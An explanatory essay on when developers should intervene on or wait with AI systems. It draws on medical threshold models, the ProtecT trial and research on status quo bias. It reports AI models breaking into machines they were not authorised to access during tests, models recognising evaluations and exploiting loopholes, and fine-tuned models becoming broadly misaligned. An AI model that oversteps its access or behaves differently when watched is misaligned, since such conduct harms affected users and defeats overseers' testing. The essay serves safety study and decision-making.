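# When to Intervene and When to Wait in High-Stakes Decisions about AI

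## The choice between intervening and waiting

In AI safety, an intervention deliberately modifies, restricts or halts an AI system or its development. Developers and regulators often have to decide whether to intervene before they know if a danger is real, and both acting and waiting can do harm. Doctors face a similar choice when they consider treating a patient without a firm diagnosis, as do people deciding whether to prepare for a storm that may miss them. The simplest mathematics for the AI decision comes from medicine and weather forecasting.

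Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that tens of millions of people use to write software, answer customers' letters and summarise medical records, and it works well. In a routine test, engineers give the assistant long tasks inside a simulated computer network, and in a handful of several hundred runs it breaks into machines it isn't authorised to access. This might be a real tendency that will eventually appear in a customer's network, or a quirk of the simulation. The case is invented, but it resembles a real one. In September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, spontaneously carried out simulated cyberattacks at significantly higher rates than two of its predecessors, according to Vanguard's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

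A weak warning sign from a test is hard to interpret. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, observes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and more often exploit loopholes in them. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, so the sign can understate the danger. A model that looks for loopholes may do something in a test that it would have no occasion to do elsewhere, in which case the sign overstates the danger.

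### What the developer can do

The company can leave the assistant alone, monitor it, modify it, restrict it or halt it. Modifying the assistant means changing the system itself, usually by training it further. Restricting it means leaving the system unchanged but limiting who may use it, how much, or for what. Halting it means stopping its training, testing or deployment, either permanently or with the expectation of resuming.

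In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list measures for a model already in use, most of which are restrictions. A developer can block particular users, cap requests per hour, filter dangerous outputs, forbid high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing. The developer can also modify the model to try to remove a specific capability, such as designing pathogens. O'Brien and his colleagues caution that one common method, training on people's ratings of the model's answers, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying capability. Options for halting the model range from withdrawing it from the market, to switching off the machines that run it, to deleting it.

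Developers can combine these measures. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company discovers that people are using its model to run a political destabilisation campaign. It brings back an hourly limit on requests for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy firms. These measures depend on users reaching the model through the company's own interface. Once the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, anyone can run a copy, and the restrictions are largely unenforceable.

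Governments can also intervene. Under *Article 93* of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. *Article 3* defines the last two measures for AI systems. A withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a recall takes back or disables one that organisations already have.

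Monitoring alone does not change the assistant, so its value depends on what the company has arranged to do with the findings. Watchful waiting means holding back while monitoring, with a stated condition for acting later. Here the company might repeat the test every week on a larger set of tasks, search its records of real use for similar break-ins, and commit to restricting the assistant if it finds one. Neglect means holding back when nobody is monitoring, or when whoever is monitoring has no way to get a decision made. The EU AI Act draws a similar distinction. It defines post-market monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, so a company that stored its logs and never read them would not be doing it.

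Leaving the assistant alone is not necessarily neglect either. A company may have estimated the danger and found it too small to justify even monitoring. On the day of the test result, an outsider cannot distinguish between a careful company that waits, a careful company that does nothing and a negligent company. Their differences become visible when a second warning arrives.

### The two errors

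The company can make two kinds of mistake. It can intervene when the assistant would never have broken into anyone's network, needlessly spending money and degrading or removing a service that people relied on. Or it can fail to intervene when it should have, or do so only after the best time to act has passed.

Governments can make both errors too. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. A policymaker who acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one who waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Unlike the company's case, their account of acting early includes interventions that disappoint even though the danger is real, because they are aimed at the wrong thing.

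A signal leads to an error only through a decision about how to respond. A false alarm, meaning a signal of danger where there is none, does little harm until somebody acts on it. It is also hard to tell in hindsight which error the company made. If the company restricts the assistant and no break-in follows, the restriction may have prevented one or may have been pointless, and the months afterwards look the same in both cases.

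### The simplest rule

To weigh the errors against each other, the company needs a baseline. This default is what happens if nobody intervenes, including any danger that grows in the meantime. Let *p* be the probability of harm under the default and *L* the loss if that harm occurs. Let *e* be the share of that loss that the intervention averts. Let *C* be the total expense and harm caused by intervening, including staff time, lost revenue, and any harm to users and the people who depend on them.

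If the company never acts, its expected loss is *pL*. If it acts now, it pays *C* for certain and still bears whatever part of the loss the intervention fails to avert, which makes an expected loss of *C* + (1 − *e*)*pL*. Acting now is better than never acting when

*C* + (1 − *e*)*pL* < *pL*

and subtracting (1 − *e*)*pL* from both sides leaves

*peL* > *C*.

Dividing by *eL* gives the threshold probability, the probability of harm above which acting now is better than never acting:

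*p*\* = *C* / (*eL*).

If the loss is 100, the cost of intervening is 8, and the intervention averts 80 percent of the loss, the threshold is 8 / (0.8 × 100), or 10 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and the units are arbitrary.

| Probability of harm | Expected loss if the company never acts | Expected loss if it acts now |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 9 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 20 | 12 |

The threshold is low because the two errors are so unequal. If no harm was coming, intervening loses 8. If harm was coming, the loss is 100 without intervention and 28 with it (the 8, plus the 20 that the intervention fails to avert), so failing to intervene loses an extra 72. That is nine times as much, so intervening makes sense once the odds of harm are better than one to nine. If a company intervened every time the probability was just above 10 percent, about nine in ten of its interventions would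 be unnecessary. Each decision would still have been right on these figures, so a needless intervention does not prove bad judgement.

Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. Pauker and Kassirer set it out in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the basic formula as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who does not. A benefit of 72 and a harm of 8 again give a threshold of 10 percent. The paper also derives a version that matches the AI formula term for term, dividing the harm of treatment by the treatment's effectiveness times the harm of the disease.

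They add a multiplier for patients who do not weigh the two kinds of harm equally. This matters outside medicine too, because many people think it is worse to cause an injury than to fail to prevent one. A developer who counted the harm from intervening double would need a probability of 20 percent before acting. This is mathematically valid, but the developer should state the weighting openly, since it raises the threshold as much as doubling the actual harm would.

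They also warn that if a disease is defined by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, a careless analyst counts the event twice, once in the probability *p* and once in the value of the outcome. In the AI case, it is easy to confuse the probability that the assistant has a dangerous tendency with *p*, the probability that such a tendency exists and leads to harm. Suppose the test result suggests a 20 percent chance that the tendency is real, and a real tendency would lead to a serious break-in half the time. Then *p* is 10 percent, exactly at the threshold, and a company that used 20 percent would overstate the danger by a factor of two and act on it.

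Meteorologists use a simpler version of this rule. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on weather forecasting, credits Thompson (1952) with the model in which one should prepare for bad weather whenever its probability exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss from being unprepared. This version assumes that preparation prevents the whole loss, and with the figures above it gives a threshold of 8 percent. The earlier threshold is two points higher because the intervention is only 80 percent effective.

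The same forecast can justify opposite decisions. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) shows that when the forecast probability of rain is 10 percent, people whose ratio of cost to loss is below 10 percent should take precautions and people with a higher ratio should not. A firm that drafts advertisements with the assistant and a firm that lets it administer a hospital's computers could therefore agree on what a test result means and rightly respond differently. The example also assumes that the forecast is reliable. Forecasters can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days they gave a 10 percent chance, but a developer facing an unfamiliar danger has few comparable cases to check against, so its estimate of *p* is partly a matter of judgement.

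*C* and *e* differ between interventions, so each intervention has its own threshold. A limit on requests might have a low *C* but avert little of the loss, while a full halt might avert nearly all of it but have a very high *C*. If several interventions pass their thresholds, the best choice is the one with the largest expected gain, *peL* − *C*, which may not be the one with the lowest threshold. Even a well-aimed modification can make a model less useful. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described "a trade off" between keeping a model within its authorised scope and keeping it persistent when it meets obstacles.

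### What the rule leaves out

The threshold comes from comparing acting now with never acting, but real developers can nearly always act later. At a probability of 12 percent, the assistant is over the threshold because acting now has an expected loss of 10.4, against 12 for never acting. Even so, the company might do better still to run a more accurate test next week and decide then. Waiting can also be useful below the threshold. At 5 percent, intervening would be wasteful, but it may well be worth monitoring the assistant in case the probability rises.

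Pauker and Kassirer built part of this into their medical model. When a further diagnostic test is available, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* uses two thresholds instead of one. Below the lower threshold, the doctor withholds treatment. Above the higher one, the doctor treats without testing. Between the two, the doctor tests and bases the decision on the result. The width of this middle band depends on the test's reliability and risks, and on the benefits and risks of treatment.

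Being able to act later is not a sufficient reason to wait. In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) argues that waiting can be better than acting now only if the decision-maker expects to be better informed later or expects the action to become more beneficial. Otherwise, they will face the same decision, or a worse one, with the same information. He also notes that delay often reduces the benefits of acting and sometimes makes acting impossible. Anyone estimating option value, the economists' term for what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known, has to weigh those losses against the gain in knowledge.

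It is uncertain how much an AI developer would learn by waiting. Some knowledge arrives with time alone, as when outside researchers publish a better test, but some comes only from watching the system in use, which a halt would cut short. Meanwhile, the default may get worse. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model can become more dangerous after release because researchers and users find new ways to build on it, such as connecting it to other software or running it in repeated loops without supervision. In their destabilisation scenario, the company had raised its hourly limit at its users' request after a long period of safe use, which made a whole class of autonomous programs practical. An estimate of *p* may therefore be out of date within a few months.

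The rule also treats *e* and *C* as fixed properties of the intervention, though both depend on what other people do. O'Brien and colleagues expect that a shutdown may drive customers to competitors, and that cautious companies may fall behind less cautious ones. Suppose a company halts its assistant, but half of the harm this would have prevented happens anyway because users move to a rival's assistant with the same flaw. Then *e* falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the threshold doubles to 20 percent, although nobody has learned anything new about the assistant. If the rival halts its own system in response, the first company's halt prevents more loss than its own assistant would have caused, and the threshold falls.

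## When watchful waiting is a sound strategy

When a company restricts its AI assistant and no break-in follows, nobody can tell whether the restriction was necessary. Medical researchers can answer the equivalent question by randomly assigning hundreds of patients to immediate treatment or monitoring and counting the deaths in each group. A British trial did this for early prostate cancer and followed the men for a median of 15 years. Its results show how waiting can help or harm patients, and they help identify the conditions under which waiting might also work for AI.

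### Two kinds of waiting in medicine

Localised prostate cancer has not spread beyond the prostate gland. Doctors often find it in men without symptoms, through a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein the gland produces. They can try to cure it by removing the prostate or by radiotherapy, but many of these tumours grow so slowly that the patient would die of something else first.

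Active surveillance is one way to hold off treatment. *Prostate Cancer*, a review of the disease's history and treatment, describes it as close monitoring, usually with PSA tests, repeat biopsies and MRI scans, that keeps curative treatment available in case the disease progresses. Doctors also monitor men who are not fit for curative treatment or do not want it. If symptoms develop, these men receive hormone therapy, which slows the cancer without curing it. Prostate specialists usually reserve the name "watchful waiting" for this second approach. In the broader sense that applies to AI, both count as watchful waiting, because both combine monitoring with a stated condition for acting.

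Active surveillance and watchful waiting differ in what the doctor can still achieve when it is time to act. A company that monitors its assistant so that it can restrict it before a serious break-in is doing something like active surveillance, while one that monitors it only to know which customers to compensate afterwards has given up on preventing the loss.

### The ProtecT trial

The ProtecT trial (Prostate Testing for Cancer and Treatment) enrolled 82,429 British men aged 50 to 69 for PSA testing between 1999 and 2009. Doctors diagnosed localised cancer in 2,664 of them, and 1,643 agreed to be randomly assigned a treatment. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) report the randomised men's outcomes after a median of 15 years, with complete follow-up for 98 percent.

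Men in the monitoring group had a PSA test every three months in the first year and every six to twelve months after that. If the PSA level rose by at least 50 percent within a year, or if the patient or his doctor was worried, the doctors reviewed the case. They could then continue monitoring, order more tests or offer treatment. According to *Strategies adopted by men to deal with uncertainty and anxiety*, a study of how patients coped with monitoring, the trial's staff told the men that the cancer might progress undetected and that they might miss the chance of a cure.

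| Outcome | Active monitoring (545 men) | Surgery (553 men) | Radiotherapy (545 men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Died of any cause | 124 (22.8%) | 117 (21.2%) | 115 (21.1%) |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |
| Started long-term hormone therapy | 69 (12.7%) | 40 (7.2%) | 42 (7.7%) |
| Had surgery or radiotherapy at any point | 333 (61.1%) | 500 (90.4%) | 504 (92.5%) |

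Few men in any group died of prostate cancer, and chance could easily account for the differences between the groups. But with only 45 such deaths, the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect. The rate of death from prostate cancer in the surgery group was 0.66 times the rate in the monitoring group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.39. Surgery might therefore have cut that rate by about two-thirds or raised it by about two-fifths. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, a review of how doctors manage low-risk prostate cancer, cautions that the lack of a difference in mortality does not prove the options equivalent on every outcome.

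Cancer did, however, spread in about twice as many men assigned to monitoring as men assigned to surgery, or one extra man for every 21 monitored. Hamdy and colleagues had expected the extra cases seen by year 10 to lead to more deaths by year 15, but this did not happen. They think newer drugs probably helped men with advanced disease live longer.

In exchange, many of the monitored men avoided or postponed the harms of treatment. *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring*, an economic analysis of the same trial, summarises six years of the men's own reports. Surgery damaged sexual function and continence more than monitoring did, and radiotherapy damaged sexual and bowel function more. General physical and mental health did not differ between the groups.

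The trial compared treating at once with treating later if necessary, so it does not show that treatment is useless. By the end, 61 percent of the monitored men had had surgery or radiotherapy, and 24 percent were alive without any treatment for the cancer. About 30 percent had switched to treatment within three years. Hamdy and colleagues observe that many of these men switched without evidence that the cancer had progressed, and suspect that the men or their doctors had become anxious. People who decide to wait can therefore end up intervening without having learned anything new.

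The monitored men also did well even though doctors had misjudged many of the tumours. Doctors initially considered about 77 percent of the men to be at low risk, but newer classification methods put up to 34 percent of the men at intermediate or high risk. Of the 104 men whose cancer spread, about half had the lowest grade of tumour at diagnosis. The low death rate therefore cannot be due only to doctors choosing men with harmless cancers.

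Hamdy and colleagues contrast their results with those of a Scandinavian trial in which surgery consistently did better than watchful waiting. The Scandinavian patients already had symptoms, half of them had signs of disease outside the prostate, and the men who waited did not receive active surveillance. Since both the patients and the monitoring differed from those in ProtecT, the comparison cannot show which difference mattered more. ProtecT's figures may also be out of date, because its monitoring relied mainly on PSA tests, without the MRI scans that doctors now use.

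Thyroid cancer shows what can happen when doctors look harder for a disease and treat what they find without waiting. Around 2000, South Korean doctors began screening large numbers of healthy adults with ultrasound. They found many times more thyroid cancers than before, yet the death rate from the disease barely changed. This is overdiagnosis, the detection of a real disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. Most of these patients had all or part of the gland removed, and many of them need replacement hormones for life. An AI company that developed more sensitive tests could similarly find more real tendencies that would never lead to harm in use. If it retrained the assistant after each finding, accurate tests would lead to needless interventions.

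### Four conditions for waiting

The medical evidence suggests that waiting is a good strategy when four conditions hold:

- The danger grows slowly compared with the interval between checks.
- The checks detect it.
- Treatment still works when it comes later.
- Early treatment does real harm.

The example of the company's assistant shows how much each condition matters. The loss *L* is 100, intervening costs 8 (*C*), and an intervention averts 80 percent of the loss (*e*). Let *d* be the probability that, if harm is on its way, monitoring reveals it early enough for the company to intervene. This probability combines the first two conditions, since it will be low if the danger grows too fast or if the checks miss it. When the company catches the danger it loses *C* + (1 − *e*)*L*, or 28, and when it does not it loses 100. Leaving aside the cost of monitoring and of false alarms, the expected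 loss from waiting is

*p*[*d*(*C* + (1 − *e*)*L*) + (1 − *d*)*L*].

Suppose the probability of harm *p* is 20 percent, twice the threshold.

| Case | Expected loss if the company acts now | Expected loss if it waits and monitors |
|---|---|---|
| It catches 90% of real dangers in time | 12 | 7.0 |
| It catches only 50% in time | 12 | 12.8 |
| It catches 90%, but a late intervention averts only 40% of the loss | 12 | 14.2 |
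| It catches 90%, but intervening costs only 1 | 5 | 5.8 |

Waiting is the better choice in the first case because the company pays for the intervention only if it turns out to be necessary. It is the worse choice in each of the other cases, where one condition fails. With the original figures, waiting is better only if the company catches at least 56 percent of real dangers in time. The monitoring has to be better when the probability of harm is higher. At *p* = 50 percent, it would have to catch 89 percent.

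**Pace.** ProtecT's checks came months apart, while the disease took years to become dangerous. Even after the cancer had spread, some men lived for another 10 to 20 years. For AI, the relevant interval is the time between checks plus the time it takes to decide and act. A danger that doubles every three months grows by about 5 percent in a week, but sixteenfold in a year. A company can search its assistant's records every day, so a gradual rise in attempted break-ins would leave it time to respond. But a program can break into a network within hours, between two daily checks. The company needs to intervene in advance against this danger, with a safeguard that blocks the attack as it happens.

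Keeping pace with frontier development, the building of ever more capable models, is harder because evidence about risks lags behind capabilities, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Behaviour can also change from one model to the next, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, so a developer can't rely on an older model's clean record when it releases a new one. If a thorough evaluation takes longer than the gap between releases, its results will describe a model the developer has already replaced.

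**Detection.** PSA tests miss some cancers, but testing doesn't change how much PSA a tumour produces. An AI model, however, may behave differently during a test, since evidence from Bengio and colleagues suggests that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

This limits what the company can learn by repeating a test. Suppose each test has a 50 percent chance of missing a dangerous tendency. If the errors are independent, four tests will all miss it only about 6 percent of the time. But if the tests miss it because the model recognises that kind of test, all four may fail together, and the chance of missing it stays close to 50 percent. The company would learn more from varied tests, or from records of real use, where there is no test to recognise. But those records reveal a dangerous act only after a customer has been exposed to it.

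Watchful waiting depends on being able to intervene effectively later. A company that runs an AI assistant on its own computers can restrict it next month about as well as it can today, provided that nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. If the company publishes the model's weights, it can keep monitoring but can no longer restrict the copies other people run. Some harms are also irreversible. For example, switching off an assistant does not recover medical records it has already helped someone steal.

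**Harm from early treatment.** Restricting, retraining or halting an AI system can do harm, but this condition holds more clearly for some interventions than others. A company has little reason to wait for more evidence before improving the assistant's logging, which has few drawbacks and makes the rest of the monitoring more useful. A company in doubt can therefore take measures like this at once and hold back only on those with serious drawbacks.

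These conditions make waiting easiest to defend when a model stays on its developer's computers, the developer monitors it in varied ways, and its plausible failures are gradual or small. The case for waiting is weaker in frontier development, where the pace is fast and a model may recognise when it is being tested.

### Stable, quiet and drifting situations

A company can't tell from six months without an incident whether its situation is stable, quiet or drifting. In a stable situation, disturbances fade, as when a person's temperature returns to normal after a run. In a quiet situation, a danger grows unseen, as when a cancer spreads before any scan reveals it. In a drifting situation, the surrounding conditions are changing. For example, a sea wall that has kept out every storm for 50 years can fail in an ordinary storm if the sea level has risen.

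The company needs different evidence to recognise stability, quiet danger and drift. To show that a situation is stable, it can introduce a small disturbance and see whether the effects die away. To rule out a quiet danger, it has to look for the danger itself, since a lack of incidents is weak evidence of safety. To notice drift, it has to track the conditions on which its earlier safety record depended. Drift can also be favourable. For example, the men in ProtecT's monitoring group probably benefited from drugs that became available while they waited.

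The situation around a deployed model usually drifts, even if the model's weights never change, because people keep finding new uses and tools for it. An assistant that was harmless when it could only draft letters may be dangerous once a customer allows it to send them. Fixed weights do provide some stability, because if a user manipulates the model into misbehaving, the effect normally ends with the conversation unless the company has given the model a memory that carries over.

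The danger can also grow unnoticed. Suppose an AI assistant has a flaw that leads to a break-in once in ten million tasks. A test of several hundred runs will almost certainly miss it, and a trial with a few customers may miss it too. If the company then expands from one million tasks a month to 100 million, the expected number of break-ins rises a hundredfold, from one every ten months to ten every month, even though the flaw itself hasn't changed.

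Frontier AI development is meant to keep changing, since its purpose is to produce systems that can do what earlier ones could not. Nothing in the process automatically returns it to its previous state after a disturbance. Changes can also go unnoticed to the extent that capabilities grow faster than developers can measure them. A good safety record may show that developers handled past systems competently, but it is not evidence that the process is stable.

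### Does the status quo deserve deference?

When it is unclear whether a situation is stable, people often fall back on a presumption in favour of leaving things as they are. The English writer G. K. Chesterton gave a well-known argument for this in *The Thing* (1929). He imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. Chesterton replied that the reformer should first find out what the fence is for, and only then ask to remove it. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

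1. Fences do not grow by themselves, so somebody put this one there on purpose.
2. People who go to that trouble usually have a reason.
3. The reformer's failure to see the reason is weak evidence that there isn't one.
4. The reason may still apply.

The reformer should therefore investigate before acting. He may still remove the fence afterward, and once he understands its purpose he may well decide that the purpose is obsolete.

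For AI, the argument is strongest when used to defend safeguards. In the destabilisation scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, the company raised the hourly limit on requests after a long period of safe use. Somebody had set that limit for a reason, and it may have been part of why use had been safe.

It works less well in defence of a model's existing behaviour. The assistant's tendency to break into other machines came from training, which adjusts the weights to improve the model's score on many tasks, and not from an engineer's decision. The tendency might still be connected to something useful, such as persistence, so engineers have reason to look for side effects before they remove it. But nobody can yet explain most of what a large model's weights do, so engineers could change hardly anything if they had to understand each behaviour fully first. It is more reasonable to expect them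 to investigate in proportion to the harm a mistake could do, and only for as long as it is safe to wait.

#### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, argue that deference to the status quo is often a mistake. They define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Their main example is a hypothetical treatment that safely raises human intelligence. Many people expect that its overall consequences would be bad, but hardly anyone thinks it would be good to lower intelligence. Bostrom and Ord's argument against this combination of views can be set out in four steps:

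1. A quantity such as intelligence can take many values, and only a few of them are local optima, from which a small change in either direction makes things worse.
2. Without a special reason, it is therefore unlikely that the present value happens to be a local optimum.
3. Anyone who thinks that an increase and a decrease would both be bad has to explain why the position can't be improved by changing this quantity.
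4. If they can't explain it, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

An AI company could apply the test to how readily its assistant refuses doubtful requests. If its managers believe that a stricter setting and a looser one would both be worse, they should be able to say why. They would have a good answer if the company had tried several settings and chosen the one that worked best, but not if the setting was a by-product of the last round of training.

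Bostrom and Ord consider several ways to meet the challenge. One is to argue that evolution has found the best value, as it may have for the size of the human heart relative to the body. They reply that our environment has changed since we evolved, and that evolution favours reproduction, which is not the same as a good life. A similar reply applies to AI training. Customers use a model in settings that its training did not include, and a model that scores highly in training may not do what they need.

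Another answer is that a person can oppose change in both directions without believing that the present position is best, because the transition costs may outweigh the benefits. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, which has been reluctant to adopt the metric system even though few people doubt that it is superior. They accept that this reasoning is sometimes correct, and that it would justify leaving everyone's height alone even if people could safely become four inches taller. They think it fails for intelligence because the benefits would be permanent and the transition costs would come only once.

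If a company expects to replace its AI assistant in six months, the benefit of a change made now lasts only six months, and customers have to adapt twice, first to the change and then to the replacement. The company might reasonably leave a mediocre setting in place until the next version, but not a dangerous one.

Defenders of the status quo can also point to the risks of change. Bostrom and Ord respond that unexpected results may be good as well as bad, so uncertainty favours leaving things as they are only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. This agrees with the threshold rule, in which uncertainty matters through the probability and size of the losses.

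The reversal test applies to quantities that can vary continuously, and Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that it is less conclusive about very large changes. It can challenge someone who believes that AI development is proceeding at exactly the right speed, and that both a slightly faster and a slightly slower pace would be worse. It is much less useful for judging a complete halt. It also doesn't count against someone who would prefer slower development, since that person is not defending the present pace.

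#### Two meanings of the status quo

Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test, which handles transition costs better. They imagine that a poison has entered the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to compensate, and it seems clear that people should take it. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than they were originally. It would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this. If the higher level of intelligence is worth keeping then, there is a strong case that the therapy would have been worthwhile even without the poison.

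The test separates two meanings of "status quo": the present value of some quantity, which people sometimes have to intervene to preserve, and the default, which is what happens if nobody intervenes. In the story, taking the therapy preserves the status quo in the first sense, and later declining to poison the water preserves it in the second.

For a deployed model, the two meanings of "status quo" often lead to the same choice, since leaving the model alone also keeps it as it is. For frontier development they conflict, because capabilities rise by default and companies would have to pause to keep them at their present level. Both sides of a debate about a pause can therefore claim to defend the status quo, so a general presumption in its favour cannot settle the matter, and they have to compare the consequences of pausing and continuing.

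### Bias toward inaction and bias toward action

Psychologists have found that people often judge harm from acting more severely than equal or greater harm from failing to act, a tendency they call omission bias. In an experiment in *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990), 53 undergraduates considered a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the disease completely, but its side effects would kill some children, not necessarily the ones who would have died of the disease. The students stated the highest risk from side effects that they thought the government should tolerate in a compulsory vaccination programme.

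Any vaccine risk below 10 would save lives overall. Yet 23 percent of the students would tolerate no risk, 57 percent set a limit between 1 and 8, and only 9 percent accepted 9 or more. When the students heard that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47 percent accepted a risk of 9. Raising the vaccine's price fivefold made almost no difference, so the students were not simply trying to save money.

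A second experiment by Ritov and Baron gives a rough measure of the effect's strength. Students deciding whether to vaccinate their own hypothetical child would accept, on average, a death rate of up to about 5.5 per 10,000 from the vaccine to avoid a rate of 10 per 10,000 from the disease. In effect, they counted a death from the vaccine as nearly twice as bad as a death from the disease. A developer that weighed the harm from intervening the same way would raise its threshold for acting on the assistant from 10 percent to about 18 percent.

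Students became still more reluctant when they learned that only some children were vulnerable to the side effects and that no test could show which ones. The average limit fell to about 4.4, although the overall probability of death was the same. Ritov and Baron conclude that missing information can discourage people from acting even when they cannot get it. If this carries over to AI, a developer might keep putting off a restriction because nobody can say which customers it would hurt, even with a good estimate of the total harm.

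These were hypothetical questions put to small groups of students, and researchers dispute how to interpret the answers. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb question whether reluctance to vaccinate reflects a bias toward omission. Ritov and Baron believe that the difference between causing a death and allowing one is morally irrelevant when the decision-maker knows the consequences of both options, but many philosophers disagree.

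Ritov and Baron also note that people sometimes favour action instead, for example when they hold a position of responsibility. Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007), in *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers*, looked for this tendency among professionals with a great deal at stake. A penalty kick reaches the goal in about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to decide at about the same time as the kicker shoots whether to dive left, dive right or stay in the centre. In the 286 penalties the researchers analysed from top leagues and championships, goalkeepers dived 94 percent of the time. They saved 14 percent of kicks when they dived left, 13 percent when they dived right, and 33 percent when they stayed in the centre.

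Bar-Eli and colleagues suggest that goalkeepers dive because others expect it. A goalkeeper who dives the wrong way has visibly tried, while one who stands still and concedes a goal seems to have done nothing. Of the 32 leading Israeli goalkeepers they surveyed, 25 considered diving more normal than staying in the centre. The evidence about regret was weaker. About half of the goalkeepers said they would feel as bad as possible about any goal. Of the 15 whose answers differed between the options, 11 would feel worse after staying in the centre and 4 after diving.

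The conclusion that goalkeepers make a mistake is open to doubt. They stayed in the centre only 18 times and made 6 saves, too few to support a firm conclusion. If they stayed there more often, kickers would aim at the sides, and the advantage of staying would shrink. Bar-Eli and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the centre was the best choice given how kickers behaved at the time. *Should I stay or should I go?* reanalyses the data with 1,043 more penalties from the German Bundesliga and treats the penalty as a contest in which each player responds to the other. In that analysis, goalkeepers come very close to the best possible strategy. The survey is still evidence that people can feel pressure to act.

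Omission bias and action bias may have a common source. Bar-Eli and colleagues draw on norm theory, which holds that people regret a bad outcome more when it follows from an abnormal choice. If so, people will be too slow to act where inaction is normal and too quick where action is normal. What counts as normal can also change with recent events. Bar-Eli and colleagues conjecture that central bankers might feel pressure to "do something" after the economy has done badly, even if the risks of a change outweigh its benefits, and to leave everything alone after it has done well.

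An AI company could face pressure to wait and pressure to intervene within a single year, even if its own estimate of the danger stays at 12 percent. While its assistant is popular and nothing has gone wrong, a manager who restricts it will have to justify the decision. In the week after a rival's model has hacked a hospital, the manager will instead have to justify leaving the assistant alone.

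## How changing, restricting or stopping an AI system can cause harm

Waiting makes most sense when early intervention does real harm. The threshold rule represents that harm as a single number, *C*, but retraining an assistant, limiting its use and switching it off cause harm in different ways. A company also needs to know how much of the harm it could avoid by intervening more carefully, because avoidable harm is a poor reason to wait.

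### Why changing one behaviour can change others

Developers usually modify a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. To stop an AI assistant from breaking into other machines, for example, engineers might train it on a few thousand tasks in which it stays within its own network. But the same weights contribute to many behaviours, so a change that fixes one behaviour also shifts others.

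If training moves a model's weights by a small amount Δ, another behaviour *f* changes by roughly ∇*f* · Δ. To calculate this, engineers would multiply the sensitivity of *f* to each weight by the change in that weight, then add up billions of products. They would have to repeat this for every behaviour that matters, including those nobody has thought of. In practice, they find a side effect if they test for it or if users complain.

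In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that these side effects can extend far beyond the subject of the training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for programming help. Every answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. In conversations unrelated to code, the retrained model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on a narrow fault produces harmful behaviour in many other areas.

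The original experiment had two control models. One trained on secure answers to the same requests. The other trained on the same insecure answers, but the users in its examples had asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Betley and his colleagues suggested that the user's request mattered because it explained the flawed code without implying that the assistant had bad intentions.

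*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20 percent on eight questions that the researchers had selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but 6 percent on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

#### The persona explanation

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not cause it. One model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a model for wrong answers without giving it any to copy. A reward carries much less information than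 thousands of written examples, so they suspected the training was drawing on something already present in the model.

They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret. Out of 2.1 million patterns, they took the 1,000 that had strengthened most after the bad training and tested the effect of boosting each one. The pattern with the strongest effect is normally active when a text quotes morally questionable characters. Boosting this "toxic persona" pattern made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the retrained models.

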